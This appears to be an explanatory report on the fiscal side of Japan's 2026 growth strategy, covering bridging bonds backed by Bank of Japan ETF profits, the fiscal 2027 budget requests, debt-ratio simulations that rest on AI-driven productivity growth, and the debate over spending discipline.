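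A multi-year plan does not guarantee multi-year funding, because parliament still has to pass each budget. For more certainty, parliament can authorise a contract that commits the state to payments in later years, or the government can put money into a state fund that pays it out over time. Current rules normally limit budget support for such funds to three years, and the government wants to lift that limit for longer projects. In return, it promises to check results regularly and disclose more about how the funds use their money.

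Companies could plan ahead more easily, but a later government would find it harder to change course, and money could sit unused in a fund if a project fell behind.

The framework has no revenue of its own. In June, Takuya Hoshino, an economist at the Dai-ichi Life Research Institute, wrote in *骨太方針 2026 に向けた予習* (2026), a guide to the Basic Policy, that he expected the government to spend as much as it could while still lowering the debt-to-GDP ratio, rather than raise taxes or cut other spending to pay for the framework. The government is also reviewing tax breaks, subsidies and existing funds, which could free some money.

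The framework also covers regional development and problems that affect several fields, such as training and start-ups, so its total is not the state's share of the 370 trillion yen.

### Borrowing early through a special account

Part of the framework is to go into a special account with its own revenue and spending. The account is for fields "especially important to economic security", but the Basic Policy does not list them. It would raise money by issuing bridging bonds, which are government bonds with a named future source of repayment.

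Suppose the state expects to receive 1 trillion yen a year for ten years from a particular source, but wants to support new factories now. It could issue 8 trillion yen of bonds and spend the money in the first few years. It would then use the yearly revenue to repay the bonds, with up to 2 trillion yen left for interest. The bonds let the state spend the revenue sooner but don't add to it.

Japan has issued similar bonds before. Minoru Kihara, the chief cabinet secretary, cited the bonds for green technology as an example when he defended the plan to reporters, according to The Star's *Japan plans 'bridging bonds' to fund investment initiatives*. The article also mentions special bonds for childcare, and the Basic Policy treats the existing programme for AI and chips as another precedent.

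| Bonds | Source of repayment |
|---|---|
| Green transformation | A levy on fossil fuel importers from fiscal 2028, and emission permits that power companies will have to buy from fiscal 2033 |
| AI and chips | Transfers from a state investment account, which receives dividends from companies such as NTT and Japan Tobacco |
| Childcare | Contributions that people pay with their health insurance premiums |
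| The new special account | Extra profits from the Bank of Japan's sales of share funds, under the November draft |

The gap can be long. The government first issued green transformation bonds in early 2024, about four years before the levy begins, and has until fiscal 2050 to repay them. The green transformation programme also funds the first year of Noetra's model, so carbon charges should eventually repay any bonds issued for the model.

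Some of these sources are more reliable than others. The state can require fuel importers and insured workers to pay, and parliament can raise the charges if they bring in too little. The state has less control over the dividends that back the AI and chip bonds, and almost none over the share prices the new account would depend on.

### Profits from the Bank of Japan's share funds

In July the government had not named a source of repayment for the new account. The Basic Policy mentioned only additional non-tax revenue. According to EconoTimes' *Japan Plans Bridge Bonds to Be Repaid* (2026), Takaichi named a source at a growth council meeting on 6 November: the additional profit from the Bank of Japan's sales of exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold shares in many companies. Officials had not yet set the account's total or chosen its projects.

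The central bank began buying ETFs in 2010 and built up a large holding while interest rates were close to zero. The ETFs were worth 113.1 trillion yen at the end of September 2026, according to 金融界's *日本央行ETF持仓浮盈半年飙涨33%* (2026). About 76 trillion yen of that was unrealized profit, so the bank had paid about 37 trillion yen for them.

The bank will sell the ETFs gradually. On 30 October it decided to increase its annual sales from about 330 billion yen to about 860 billion yen, starting in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of Japan to Raise ETF Sales Pace to ¥860 Billion* (2026). These amounts are what the bank paid for the ETFs, and it will receive much more when it sells them.

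By law, the Bank of Japan pays its surplus to the government after dividends and other costs. Economist Taro Kimura estimated that the faster ETF sales would bring the bank about 800 billion yen a year in extra income, according to 金融界's *经济学家：日本央行加快ETF出售节奏* (2026).

A simple calculation supports this estimate. The increase in sales is 530 billion yen a year, measured at what the bank originally paid. At the end of March, the bank had about 1.5 yen of profit for every yen it had paid, which gives about 810 billion yen of extra profit a year. Share prices then rose, and by the end of September the profit was about 2 yen for every yen paid, which would make the extra profit about 1.1 trillion yen a year.

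The 76 trillion yen figure is therefore a misleading guide to what the new account can spend. Even at September's prices, the extra annual profit is less than 2% of that sum.

The government has not published how long it would take to repay the bonds. As an illustration, 800 billion yen a year could repay about 12 trillion yen of bonds over 20 years at 3% interest. Over 43 years, the time the bank would need to sell everything at the new pace, it could repay about 19 trillion yen. That is close to the state's part of the green transformation programme, but only about 5% of the strategy's 370 trillion yen.

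Share prices are the main risk. If they fell by a third from September's level, the total profit would halve, but the state would still owe the full amount of any bonds it had issued. The government could also receive less extra money if the bank's other costs rose, because the bank's payments come from its overall surplus.

The government also doesn't control the sales, because the Basic Policy leaves the methods of monetary policy to the Bank of Japan. The bank linked the faster pace of sales to increased trading in Japanese shares, so it could slow them again if the market weakened, which is when the account would most need the money.

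Faster sales mostly bring profits forward. At the old pace, the bank would have needed about 112 years to sell its ETFs, instead of 43. If share prices stayed the same, the total profit would be the same at either pace, but faster sales would leave less of it for people living later. In the magazine column *日銀ETFの巨額売却益で将来の日本財政をサポート* (阿部, 2026), Kenji Abe asked how to share the benefit between generations. Borrowing against the profits moves even more of the spending to the present. That could still be fair to later generations if the investments made them richer.

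Other policies could use the same money. Takaichi also wants to cut the consumption tax on food to 1% for two years from April 2027 without issuing deficit bonds. Kazumasa Ishii, a former Cabinet Office official and now a strategist at UBS SuMi TRUST Wealth Management, thought the central bank's payments were better suited to multi-year projects than to a large, temporary loss of tax revenue. According to 金融界, Takaichi told a lower-house committee on 6 November that the extra profits should go into growth and managing risks to the country.

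### Whether bridging bonds are different from other debt

The finance ministry classifies bridging bonds separately from deficit bonds because bridging bonds cover a temporary shortage of money and have a future source of repayment. Deficit bonds pay for ordinary spending that current revenue doesn't cover, and the state relies on future taxes in general to repay them.

If the government has to name the source of repayment and estimate how much it will bring in, it has a reason to limit the bonds to that amount, whereas deficit bonds are not tied to a specific source of repayment.

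The Basic Policy excludes the account's spending and revenue from the primary balance. It also excludes the new bridging bonds from the debt-to-GDP ratio that the government has promised to reduce, so the government could issue trillions of yen in these bonds and still report a falling ratio.

The bonds are still debt, so the state has to find buyers for them, pay interest and repay them even if the named source brings in too little. Hoshino warned in June that the plan could become a loophole for more spending, depending on which fields officials counted as important to economic security and how they arranged the repayment. The choice of ETF profits partly addresses his concern about repayment, but the government has not yet named the fields.

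If the government put the extra 800 billion yen a year from ETF profits into the ordinary budget, it could issue that much less in ordinary bonds. It gives up that reduction by putting the money into the special account.

The objection is right that bridging bonds belong in any total of what Japan owes. The finance ministry's classification is more useful for judging how likely the bonds are to add to the burden on taxpayers, but only if the ministry's forecasts of the repayment source are realistic.

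### The fiscal 2027 requests

The fiscal 2027 budget is the first test of the framework. On 4 September, Finance Minister Katayama announced that ministries had requested about 143.1 trillion yen in the general account, the main national budget. That was a record for budget requests, according to Xinhua's *Japan's FY2027 budget requests hit record 915 bln USD* (2026). This includes about 12.2 trillion yen under the new framework. Ministries also requested about 2 trillion yen of framework money for green transformation, AI and chips in the special account for energy, which brings the framework requests to about 14.2 trillion yen, according to the finance ministry's record of the news conference.

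Katayama rejected a reporter's suggestion that the total was a large increase. Governments had regularly funded permanent programmes through supplementary budgets, which add spending in autumn or later, but ministries now had to include these programmes in their main requests. She therefore compared the total with the combined fiscal 2025 supplementary budget and initial fiscal 2026 budget. The increase looks much larger against other baselines.

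| Compared with | Trillion yen | Increase to 143.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2025 supplementary budget plus initial fiscal 2026 budget | 140.6 | 2.5 |
| Fiscal 2025 budget, including its supplementary budget | 133.5 | 9.6 |
| Fiscal 2026 budget, including its first supplementary budget | 125.4 | 17.7 |
| Initial fiscal 2026 budget | 122.3 | 20.8 |

Katayama's comparison is fairer than the previous one, which sets a budget meant to cover the whole year against one that wasn't. But it is fair only if the government stops relying on large supplementary budgets. If it passes another one for fiscal 2027, total spending will rise by more than Katayama's figure suggests. Part of the increase is also for debt-servicing costs, which are unrelated to the strategy.

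The 12.2 trillion yen isn't all new money for industry either. Members of the economic council pointed out in an October paper that some of it is for programmes that governments previously funded through supplementary budgets. The total therefore can't be compared directly with the 10 trillion yen of extra yearly spending in the government's simulation.

Some requests may also be inflated. Keio University economist Takero Doi wrote in the headline of a November column, *盛れ！とばかりに各省が予算要求した｢強く豊かな日本｣投資枠* (2026), that ministries had made their framework requests as if someone had told them to pile it on. Inflating requests would be a natural response to the rules, because a ministry gets nothing beyond what it asks for, and the only penalty for asking too much is a cut by the finance ministry.

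### Looking for the AI and chip part

Xinhua reported that METI requested 5.70 trillion yen in the general account, including 4.53 trillion under the framework for AI, chips and other sectors. That 4.53 trillion is about 37% of all framework requests in the general account and almost 80% of METI's total request there. The remaining 1.2 trillion yen or so is for everything else.

Reports in August said METI would seek 7.7 or 7.8 trillion yen, about 2 trillion more than the 5.70 trillion. The figures do not contradict each other, because the higher ones most likely include the special account for energy.

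The announced totals do not give a separate figure for AI and chips, but it can be at most about 6.5 trillion yen, the sum of the 4.53 trillion and the roughly 2 trillion requested in the energy account. The true amount must be lower, because the first sum includes other industries and the second includes green transformation. For comparison, this year's budget for AI and chips is about 1.24 trillion yen.

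The upper limit applies only to requests with stated amounts. A ministry may name a programme and leave the amount blank if the government has not yet settled the policy behind it. The finance ministry and the requesting ministry then decide the amount during the autumn. METI left the amounts for AI and chips blank in 2025.

This year, the blanks include parts of the defence budget, because the government is revising its defence strategy. The defence ministry requested about 8.84 trillion yen in specified amounts, but its final request could be higher. Some requests for protection against natural disasters are also blank. Filling in the blanks could raise the 143.1 trillion yen total and the finance ministry's cuts could lower it, so the figure is neither a maximum nor a forecast.

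### The aim of about 40 trillion yen in new bonds

The Basic Policy requires the government to decide how much it will borrow over the whole year, including for any supplementary budget. In late August, Takaichi told the Yomiuri newspaper that the government wanted to keep new bonds at around 40 trillion yen in fiscal 2027, about the same as in fiscal 2025. *Japan budget requests swell to pandemic-era scale under Takaichi* (2026), a Reuters report on AsiaOne, includes the remark and Katayama's response that it was very significant.

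The requests do not fit that aim without changes. The government forecast tax revenue of about 83 trillion yen for fiscal 2026. With the same revenue in fiscal 2027 and 40 trillion yen in new bonds, it would have 123 trillion, about 20 trillion less than the requests:

143.1 − 83 − 40 = 20.1 trillion yen

Higher tax revenue could fill some of the gap. In fiscal 2025, taxes brought in 6.4 trillion yen more than the government first estimated. The rest would have to come from other revenue, such as surpluses in special accounts and money returned by state funds, or from cuts to the requests. The planned cut in the tax on food would widen the gap unless the government also replaced the lost revenue.

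The aim is a political commitment, not a legal limit. The government has said little about whether bridging bonds count towards it. If they do not, the state could borrow 40 trillion yen for the ordinary budget and more for the special account, and still meet the aim. Any comparison with fiscal 2025 should therefore include bridging bonds in both years.

The government could meet the aim most simply by cutting the framework requests, since these have grown the most freely. But companies are deciding whether to invest based partly on the support it has promised. If the government cut funding for the roadmaps, it would borrow less but might also lose some of the private investment that makes up much of the 370 trillion yen.

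### The draft budget policy of 24 November

Each year, the government issues a short policy that guides the final weeks of work on the budget. The economic council discussed the draft for fiscal 2027 on 24 November. The draft describes Japan as at a turning point between its old economy and one led by growth, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Economy at Growth Turning Point* (2026).

The draft contains the most detailed account so far of where the money would come from. In it, Japan's Cabinet Office confirmed that the new special account would issue bridging bonds and repay them from the additional ETF profits. Officials also promised to:

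- check why past tax forecasts were wrong and use the results in the new budget
- look for unused money in special accounts and state funds
- show how much of the year's new bonds would pay for policies and how much for other costs
- put continuing programmes in the initial budget and keep supplementary budgets mainly for disasters and other urgent needs.

The draft gives no figure for new bonds, although Takaichi had mentioned 40 trillion yen three months earlier. Officials said the amount depends on decisions about revenue and spending. Omitting the figure gives the government more freedom during the negotiations, but also means nobody can use the draft to hold the government to the earlier aim.

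The government also intends to publish an implementation plan for the growth strategy by the end of the year. The plan is supposed to set out five years of public and private investment in the most important of the 62 products and technologies, and the roles of the state and companies. As far as possible, it will include the amount and timing of state support after the first year. For companies, that information could matter more than the total for fiscal 2027, because most large projects will need money for more than a year.

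An advisory council to the finance minister welcomed the move away from supplementary budgets, but warned that simply transferring the same spending to the initial budget would not be real reform. 日本時事新聞, a Japanese news site, made a similar point and wanted the government to publish how much spending it had moved and how much it had ended. It also noted that the draft sets no limit on the size of supplementary budgets. Some of the permitted reasons for these budgets, such as responding to economic conditions after the initial budget is complete, are also broad.

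### A second supplementary budget

The new rule was tested at the same meeting where officials presented it, when Takaichi told Katayama to prepare a second supplementary budget for fiscal 2026. The first had added about 3.1 trillion yen in response to the crisis in the Middle East. The published record of the meeting did not include the second budget's size, contents or date.

On 27 November, Finance Minister Katayama told reporters that the second supplementary budget would be limited to disaster response and other truly necessary spending, as 日本時事新聞's *片山財務相、2次補正は「災害対応など真に必要なもの」に限定* (2026) reported. The government had already set aside enough money to hold down petrol prices until the end of December and was discussing what to do after that.

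A small supplementary budget would be consistent with the reform. In June, Katayama proposed that any autumn supplementary budget should generally avoid extra bonds. The fiscal 2025 supplementary budget was 18.3 trillion yen. If the one for fiscal 2026 were close to that size, or included ordinary industrial subsidies, the government would be increasing the initial budget without giving up the old practice. Hoshino warned that this would make the reform meaningless and could unsettle the bond market.

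A larger supplementary budget could also include money for the growth strategy before fiscal 2027 begins. Any total for state spending on AI and chips should therefore cover both budgets, and include a programme only once if ministries move it from one to the other.

### What the cabinet still has to decide

The cabinet is due to approve the draft fiscal 2027 budget by the end of December. Readers can then replace the 12.2 trillion yen in framework requests with an approved amount, and METI's 4.53 trillion with its actual share. The finance ministry usually publishes summaries by ministry and subject, which should also show the money for AI and chips.

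The special account may take longer to become clear. Under Japanese law, the government needs legislation to create one and parliament's permission to issue bonds for purposes other than public works and certain investments. The cabinet could therefore announce a total for the account in December before it can borrow the money.

The government plans to submit the budget to parliament early in 2027 and wants it passed by the end of March, so that ministries can start spending on 1 April.

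## Judging whether the plan is affordable and the investment likely

The government can probably afford 10 trillion yen a year of extra spending until the early 2030s, because it still pays low interest on most of its existing debt. After that, the debt-to-GDP ratio keeps falling in only one of the three cases officials simulated. In that case, productivity grows more than twice as fast as in recent years and companies invest far more. Officials did not estimate how likely that case is.

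### Three cases, all with the extra spending

The Cabinet Office's *Medium- to Long-Term Economic and Fiscal Projections under Japan’s Growth Strategy* (2026) explains the June simulation in English. In the simulation, the state spends an extra 10 trillion yen in fiscal 2027 and raises that amount each year in line with prices and wages. Half of the money goes to public purchases and half to subsidies that make it cheaper for companies to invest. The simulation covers the effects up to fiscal 2040.

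Only part of the 10 trillion yen is for new industrial policy. The total also includes 2.1 trillion a year for disaster protection, 0.5 trillion for defence in fiscal 2027, and permanent programmes that governments used to fund through supplementary budgets. Spending from the planned special account would be on top of the 10 trillion.

All three cases include the extra spending, and inflation settles at about 2% in each. They differ in how well the strategy works:

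- In the full-effect case, AI and other new technologies raise the profits companies expect from investing. Research pays off, and workers and capital move to more productive uses.
- In the partial-effect case, AI still raises expected profits, but technical and market problems limit the gains from newer technologies.
- In the current-trend case, the state's spending adds to demand, but companies invest no more than past trends suggest.

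The cases differ mainly in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that more labour or capital cannot explain. More women and older people also work in the two cases where the strategy succeeds. The June paper gave no interest rates for the separate cases, so the table uses the July update from Japan's Cabinet Office.

| Fiscal 2040, unless stated | Full effect | Partial effect | Current trend |
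|---|---|---|---|
| TFP growth | 1.1% by 2031, 1.4% by 2036 | 1.1% from 2031 | About 0.6% |
| Real GDP growth | 1.8% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| GDP growth including inflation | 3.4% | 3.0% | 1.9% |
| Market interest rate on long-term bonds | 3.8% | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| Average interest rate on all government debt | 3.4% | 3.2% | 2.5% |
| Private investment, trillion yen | 238 | 225 | 177 |
| GDP, trillion yen | 1,074 | 1,043 | 930 |
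| Debt-to-GDP ratio (187.6% in fiscal 2026) | 170.6% | 174.6% | 190.6% |
| Path of the ratio | Falls throughout | Rises after fiscal 2036 | Rises from the early 2030s |

Takaichi's figures of 410 trillion yen of private investment and a GDP of nearly 1,100 trillion come from the full-effect case. The 410 trillion is the extra investment compared with the current-trend case, added up over the years, rather than total investment. In the July figures, the gap between the two cases is about 3 trillion yen in fiscal 2028 and 61 trillion in fiscal 2040. If the gap widened evenly between those years, the yearly gaps would add up to about 416 trillion, with more than three-quarters of that coming in fiscal 2034 or later. Investment figures for the next few years therefore can't show whether Japan is on course for 410 trillion.

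Even in the full-effect case, private investment falls 12 trillion yen short of the government's target of 250 trillion yen in fiscal 2040. Investment would have to grow by about 4% a year from fiscal 2028 to get that close, compared with 1.7% in the current-trend case.

Some of that growth could come from higher prices instead of more factories. According to the minutes of the July meeting, 内閣府's *令和８年第11回経済財政諮問会議・第７回日本成長戦略会議 議事要旨* (2026), Eiji Hashimoto of Nippon Steel said companies' capital spending had risen mainly because construction takes longer and costs more, while the number of projects had not increased. He blamed limits on working hours, which the trade unions want to keep, but a shortage of builders would also make construction slower and more expensive.

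The simulation also has no case without the extra spending, so nobody can use it to measure what the 10 trillion yen a year would add. Officials assumed that companies would expect higher profits and then calculated the result, so the simulation can test whether the plan is affordable if it works, but not whether it will work.

### How the ratio can fall while debt grows

Suppose an economy produces 100 trillion yen a year and its government owes 180 trillion, so the debt ratio is 180%. The economy then grows by 3%, including inflation, to 103 trillion. The government borrows 3.6 trillion yen to pay 2% interest on its debt, and taxes cover all its other spending. Its debt rises to 183.6 trillion yen, but the ratio falls to 178.3% because the economy grew faster than the debt.

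The result changes if the government borrows for other spending too, or if interest rates rise:

| Interest rate | Other spending | Debt after a year, trillion yen | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Taxes cover it | 183.6 | 178.3% |
| 2% | The government borrows 2 trillion yen | 185.6 | 180.2% |
| 4% | Taxes cover it | 187.2 | 181.7% |
| 4% | Taxes exceed it by 1.8 trillion yen | 185.4 | 180.0% |

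At 4% interest, the government needs a primary surplus of 1.8 trillion yen just to keep the ratio where it was. The general rule is:

new ratio = old ratio × (1 + interest rate) ÷ (1 + growth rate) − primary surplus as a share of GDP

The interest rate in this formula is the average on all government debt, not the current market rate. Japan issued many of its bonds when rates were close to zero, and it pays the new, higher rates only as it replaces those bonds when they mature. Officials expect an average rate of 1.3% and economic growth of 3.9% in fiscal 2027. Using those figures in the formula, the ratio falls from 187.6% to 182.7% in one year, close to the official forecast of 182.9%. Almost all of the fall comes from growth being higher than the interest rate.

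The gap then narrows, and in the full-effect case the average interest rate reaches 3.4% in fiscal 2040, the same as the growth rate. In an August commentary, Hoshino explained that the debt ratio turns out well in this case partly because of timing. Faster growth raises market interest rates, but the government's average rate takes years to catch up. In fiscal 2040 the market rate is still 0.4 percentage points above growth, so the average rate would probably keep rising. The debt ratio could then start to rise soon after the simulation ends, unless the government runs a larger surplus.

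Officials tested what would happen if market interest rates were half a percentage point higher in every year from fiscal 2028. The debt ratio in fiscal 2040 would be 4.4 percentage points higher in each case. In the full-effect case, it would stop falling at 174.3% in fiscal 2037 and rise to 175.0% by fiscal 2040. This fairly small increase in interest rates would leave the ratio rising in fiscal 2040 in all three cases.

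Weak productivity growth would raise the ratio more. If total factor productivity grew half a percentage point more slowly than in the current-trend case, the ratio would be 12 percentage points higher, at 202.6%.

The primary surplus also lowers the debt ratio less than its size suggests. In the full-effect case, the national and local governments have a combined surplus of 14.4 trillion yen in fiscal 2040. Local governments have a surplus of 19.9 trillion, and the national government still has a deficit of 5.5 trillion. Officials assumed that local governments would save part of their surplus for future spending instead of repaying debt with it, so that part doesn't lower the ratio.

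The ratio also leaves out some debt. Adding the existing special bonds for reconstruction, green transformation, and AI and chips raises the full-effect figure for fiscal 2040 from 170.6% to 173.7%. The new special account's bridging bonds would raise it further. The International Monetary Fund, which counts debt more broadly, puts Japan's at about 207% of GDP, according to Xinhua's *Japan's 10-year gov't bond yield hits highest level since Sept. 1996* (2026).

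### Whether productivity growth can double

Miku Hirano of the AI company Cinnamon questioned the productivity assumption at the June meeting. According to minutes from Japan's Cabinet Office, she argued that the debt ratio falls only if growth in total factor productivity rises from 0.5%, where it had been stuck for over 20 years, to more than 1%. She said AI would have to produce that increase.

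The official estimates are a little better than that. TFP growth averaged 0.8% a year in the 2000s, 0.7% in the 2010s and 0.5% from fiscal 2021 to 2025. But it has slowed in every decade since the 1980s, so Hirano's main point holds. To reach the 1.4% in the full-effect case, Japan would have to return to about its average rate from 1980 to early 1999, before its long period of falling prices, when its workforce was much younger.

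Officials arrived at the increase by adding six effects that researchers had estimated separately:

| Reason for faster TFP growth | Percentage points by 2031 | By 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies adopt AI faster | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Large investments replace old equipment | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Foreign companies invest more in Japan | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Companies train their staff more | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Research and development increases | 0.0 | 0.2 |
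| Workers and capital move to more productive uses | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| **Total** | **0.6** | **0.9** |

Adding these totals to the current trend of 0.6% gives 1.2% and 1.5%. Officials lowered the results to 1.1% and 1.4% because the effects could overlap.

AI directly provides a third of the increase by 2031 and less than a quarter by 2036, so Hirano somewhat overstated its role. AI also helps move workers between industries, but success depends on several other changes. For example, officials assumed that large investments, worth at least a fifth of a company's existing capital, would rise from 13.5% of the total to 21%, the average for the United States, Britain, France and Germany. The change would have to make Japanese companies' equipment 2.6 years newer on average.

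The AI estimate comes from a 2025 study by researchers at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They expected AI to raise Japan's yearly TFP growth by about 0.34 points if it spread as quickly as personal computers and the internet did, and by 0.55 points if it spread as quickly as mobile phones. Japanese officials assumed the strategy would move the country from the slower pace to the faster one and counted only the difference, about 0.2 points.

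Yutaka Matsuo, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, spoke just after Hirano and said he expected a larger gain once economists took account of recent progress in AI agents and coding. This is a reasonable criticism, since a 2025 study cannot reflect later advances in AI. The officials' current-trend case also adds nothing for the 0.34-point gain that the researchers expected even at the slower pace. AI could therefore make all three cases too pessimistic.

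Matsuo and Hirano could both be right, because Matsuo was talking mainly about how much AI could do and Hirano about how soon workplaces would use it. Matsuo agreed that the result would depend on how far companies changed their work, and he wanted them to start with the easiest uses. A small difference in TFP growth matters a great deal for the debt ratio, which eventually rises in the partial-effect case but not in the full-effect case. The main difference between the two cases is that TFP grows by 1.1% in the first and 1.4% in the second.

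The Daiwa Institute of Research also pointed out in July that TFP growth of 1.4% would be faster than in the United States, which leads in AI and whose companies already invest heavily. That makes the assumption look ambitious, although a country that is behind can sometimes grow faster for a while by adopting technology developed elsewhere.

### The end of the "fiscal bonus" in the 2030s

Daiwa's economists said Japan was in a "fiscal bonus" period, when the debt ratio can fall even if the government runs a primary deficit. Using the June simulation, they expected this period to end in the early 2030s. After that, the government would need a primary surplus to keep the ratio falling steadily. They advised the government to reach at least primary balance during the 2020s, while that is still easy.

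The July update is slightly more favourable. The average interest rate catches up with the growth rate in the early 2030s in the current-trend case, in the late 2030s in the partial-effect case and around fiscal 2040 in the full-effect case. Daiwa's dates are earlier partly because its economists grouped interest and growth with other factors, such as the money local governments save.

The government is also starting from a better position than officials expected. They now estimate a primary deficit of 0.2 trillion yen for fiscal 2025, compared with the 7 trillion they forecast in June, mainly because of higher tax revenue and unspent money. For fiscal 2027 they expect a surplus of 1.4 trillion yen, even with the extra 10 trillion of spending. In the short version of its update, the Cabinet Office makes this surplus conditional on the economy growing as forecast. According to Hoshino, the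 government sector as a whole, including social security, may have had its first surplus in 34 years in fiscal 2025. The final figures are due at the end of December.

The extra spending is therefore affordable for now, but interest is a problem later. Even in the full-effect case, where everything goes well, the national government's interest payments rise from 13 trillion yen in fiscal 2026 to 54.5 trillion in fiscal 2040, or from 16% to 40% of its tax revenue. Even if the debt ratio fell, interest would take money that the government could otherwise spend on pensions, defence or industry.

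At the July meeting, the trade union leader Tomoko Yoshino pointed out that the overall budget stays in deficit even with high growth. She asked the growth council to regularly review the deficit and interest payments as well as the debt ratio.

Other policies will compete for the same money. Daiwa estimated that a new income-linked benefit, due to take full effect in fiscal 2029, would need at least several trillion yen of permanent funding. The government hopes to find money by ending tax breaks and subsidies, but progress has been slow. Daiwa cited a news report that 13 ministries and agencies had reviewed about 120 tax breaks and clearly proposed ending only one.

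### Bond yields and the cost of borrowing

The yield on ten-year government bonds is the usual measure of what Japan pays for new long-term borrowing. It briefly rose above 2.9% in July, after the government published its draft Basic Policy. According to Daiwa, investors worried that the government might pressure the Bank of Japan. The draft cited a law requiring the bank's policy to be consistent with the government's, but did not directly mention the part protecting the bank's independence. Reports at the time said the government would revise the passage.

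The 10-year government bond yield kept rising after the cabinet approved the final version. The Straits Times' *Japan’s 10-year bond yield hits 3-decade high* (2026) reported 2.925% on 17 August, and the yield passed 3% in September. It reached 3.115% later that month, according to News On Japan's *Japan's Long-Term Interest Rate Climbs to 3.115%, Highest in 30 Years*. In mid-October it was still close to 3%, according to finance ministry data in EconoTimes' *Japan’s 10-Year Government Bond Yield Rises to 2.958% on Oct. 16* (2026).

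Yields then fell and were at 2.670% on 1 December (每日经济新闻, *日本10年期国债收益率上升3个基点至2.670%*, 2026), but had risen again to 2.810% by 4 December, the latest figure (第一财经, *日本10年期国债收益率上涨3个基点*, 2026).

The growth strategy was only one cause of the increase, and probably not the main one. News On Japan attributed the September rise to high oil prices, conflict in the Middle East and expectations that central banks would raise interest rates. The ten-year US yield had passed 5.2%. Gehrke (2026), in *JGB 10-Year Yields Slip Toward 2.6% as 40-Year Yields Lag*, cited Takayuki Miyajima, an economist at Sony Financial Group, who similarly found that Japan's ten-year yields had largely followed American ones. However, 40-year yields fell much less than ten-year yields in November. Gehrke linked this to caution about the supply of bonds, so investors may still be worried about how much Japan will borrow in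 the long run.

In the July update, officials assumed an average yield of 2.7% for fiscal 2026 and 3.0% for fiscal 2027. The early December level is within that range. If September's peak had lasted, the yield would have been about 0.4 percentage points above this year's assumption, almost as large as the increase in the officials' test of higher interest rates.

The finance ministry requested 36.64 trillion yen for debt servicing in fiscal 2027, up from 31.3 trillion in fiscal 2026, and raised the interest rate it uses for budgeting from 3.0% to 3.8%. The ministry normally adds a safety margin to the market rate, so 3.8% is not a forecast. Even so, the increase of 5.3 trillion yen is equal to more than half of the extra spending in the simulation, and none of it would fund factories or research.

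The July update also gives a better idea of how far the budget requests are from Takaichi's aim of about 40 trillion yen in new bonds. Officials expected general-account spending of 138.1 trillion yen in fiscal 2027 and 98.8 trillion in taxes and other revenue, which would leave 39.3 trillion to borrow, close to the aim. The requests exceed that spending by 5 trillion yen, of which debt servicing accounts for 3.7 trillion. This gap is much easier to close than the roughly 20 trillion yen gap that results from assuming no growth in tax revenue and no other income. But Daiwa estimates that the planned food tax cut would cost more than 4 trillion yen a year.

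Higher yields could also reduce the private investment that the plan depends on. Daiwa's economists warned that if investors demanded more interest because they distrusted the government's finances, companies would pay more to borrow and might invest less. They expected the extra spending to lead to faster inflation and higher interest rates unless it greatly increased what the economy can produce.

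### The case for spending more

Takuji Aida, the Crédit Agricole economist on the growth council, thought the greater danger was spending too little. He measures the combined borrowing of companies and the government, because one sector's borrowing becomes income for others, including households. He thinks this borrowing should be about 5% of GDP. It has been close to zero because companies save too much and the government has been too cautious. He wanted more public and private investment to create strong demand, which would give companies a reason to expand and raise wages.

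Aida concluded from the June simulation that the government could spend far more than 10 trillion yen extra a year, because the debt ratio falls substantially over the next decade if the strategy works. In July he said it was outdated to fear that state borrowing would crowd out private investment. He also wanted pension funds to invest much more of their money in Japan.

His conclusion depends heavily on the strategy's success. Another 10 trillion yen a year would be about 1.4% of GDP. If that spending produced no further growth or tax revenue, it would add roughly 18 points to the debt ratio by fiscal 2040, enough to cancel the 17-point fall in the full-effect case. Aida would expect the money to produce growth, but that is more plausible when workers and factories are idle than when companies already struggle to find builders, as Hashimoto described.

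Other members also resisted treating 10 trillion yen as a limit. Goushi Kataoka, the PwC economist, called it a hypothetical figure and warned against letting it make policy too restrictive. Masazumi Wakatabe of Waseda University wanted the government to update it regularly using actual results. Ken Kobayashi, who heads the Japan Chamber of Commerce and Industry, was more cautious. He told the July meeting that the weak yen and rapidly rising interest rates were already burdening companies and consumers, and that the government needed to keep investors' confidence.

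Hoshino expected the debt target to limit spending. Since the ratio depends on interest rates, a government that alarmed bond investors would make its target harder to reach. But the target, a "stable" fall in the ratio, is vague. All three cases meet it if the ratio only has to be lower in fiscal 2040 than in fiscal 2024, but only the full-effect case does if the ratio must also not be rising at the end. The government can make its plans look more affordable by choosing the looser definition.

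### Deciding when to stop

In June, Toshihiro Nagahama of the Dai-ichi Life Research Institute feared that officials would discourage ministries from requesting money under the new investment framework, or attach so many conditions based on past practice that companies could no longer rely on support. The framework would then be little more than an old list of requests under a new name.

In July Nagahama warned against giving out money without discipline, citing the Cool Japan Fund, a state-backed fund that invests in selling Japanese culture and products abroad. The fund had stopped approving new investments the previous summer because of poor results, and the government still had to examine what caused its accumulated losses and who was responsible. He concluded that the state needs clear rules and a way to exit before it invests.

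These views are compatible because the government can approve projects flexibly and still check them strictly afterwards. Nagahama described foreign models in a commentary, 永濱 (2026), *経済財政諮問会議（2026年7月21日）解説*. Under the US CHIPS Act, which supports chip factories, companies receive money in stages as they meet investment and production targets, and may have to return it if they miss them. France tracks its national investment plan with 16 indicators. In an earlier commentary, 永濱 (2026), *経済財政諮問会議（2026年6月25日）解説*, he proposed connecting the new framework to the government's existing reviews of spending programmes.

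Nagahama did not expect all 62 products to succeed and saw no problem with some failures. He wanted the government to manage the products as a portfolio, moving money from weak projects to stronger ones.

Hirano made the more specific proposal that the government decide in advance what counts as missing a target and who makes that judgement. She cited Harvard research showing that about three-quarters of investments in start-ups fail to return the money invested, while 10% to 20% produce most of the profit. Venture capital funds can still do well because they put more money into the successful start-ups and drop the failing ones early.

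She would make an exception for investments meant to protect Japan if foreign supplies stop, judging them by how much they reduce that risk and how much Japan can make at home. If the country let such an industry disappear, rebuilding it might take decades. The distinction is useful for antibiotics or ships, but a ministry could also use it to defend almost any struggling factory by calling it essential to national security. These projects therefore need their own targets.

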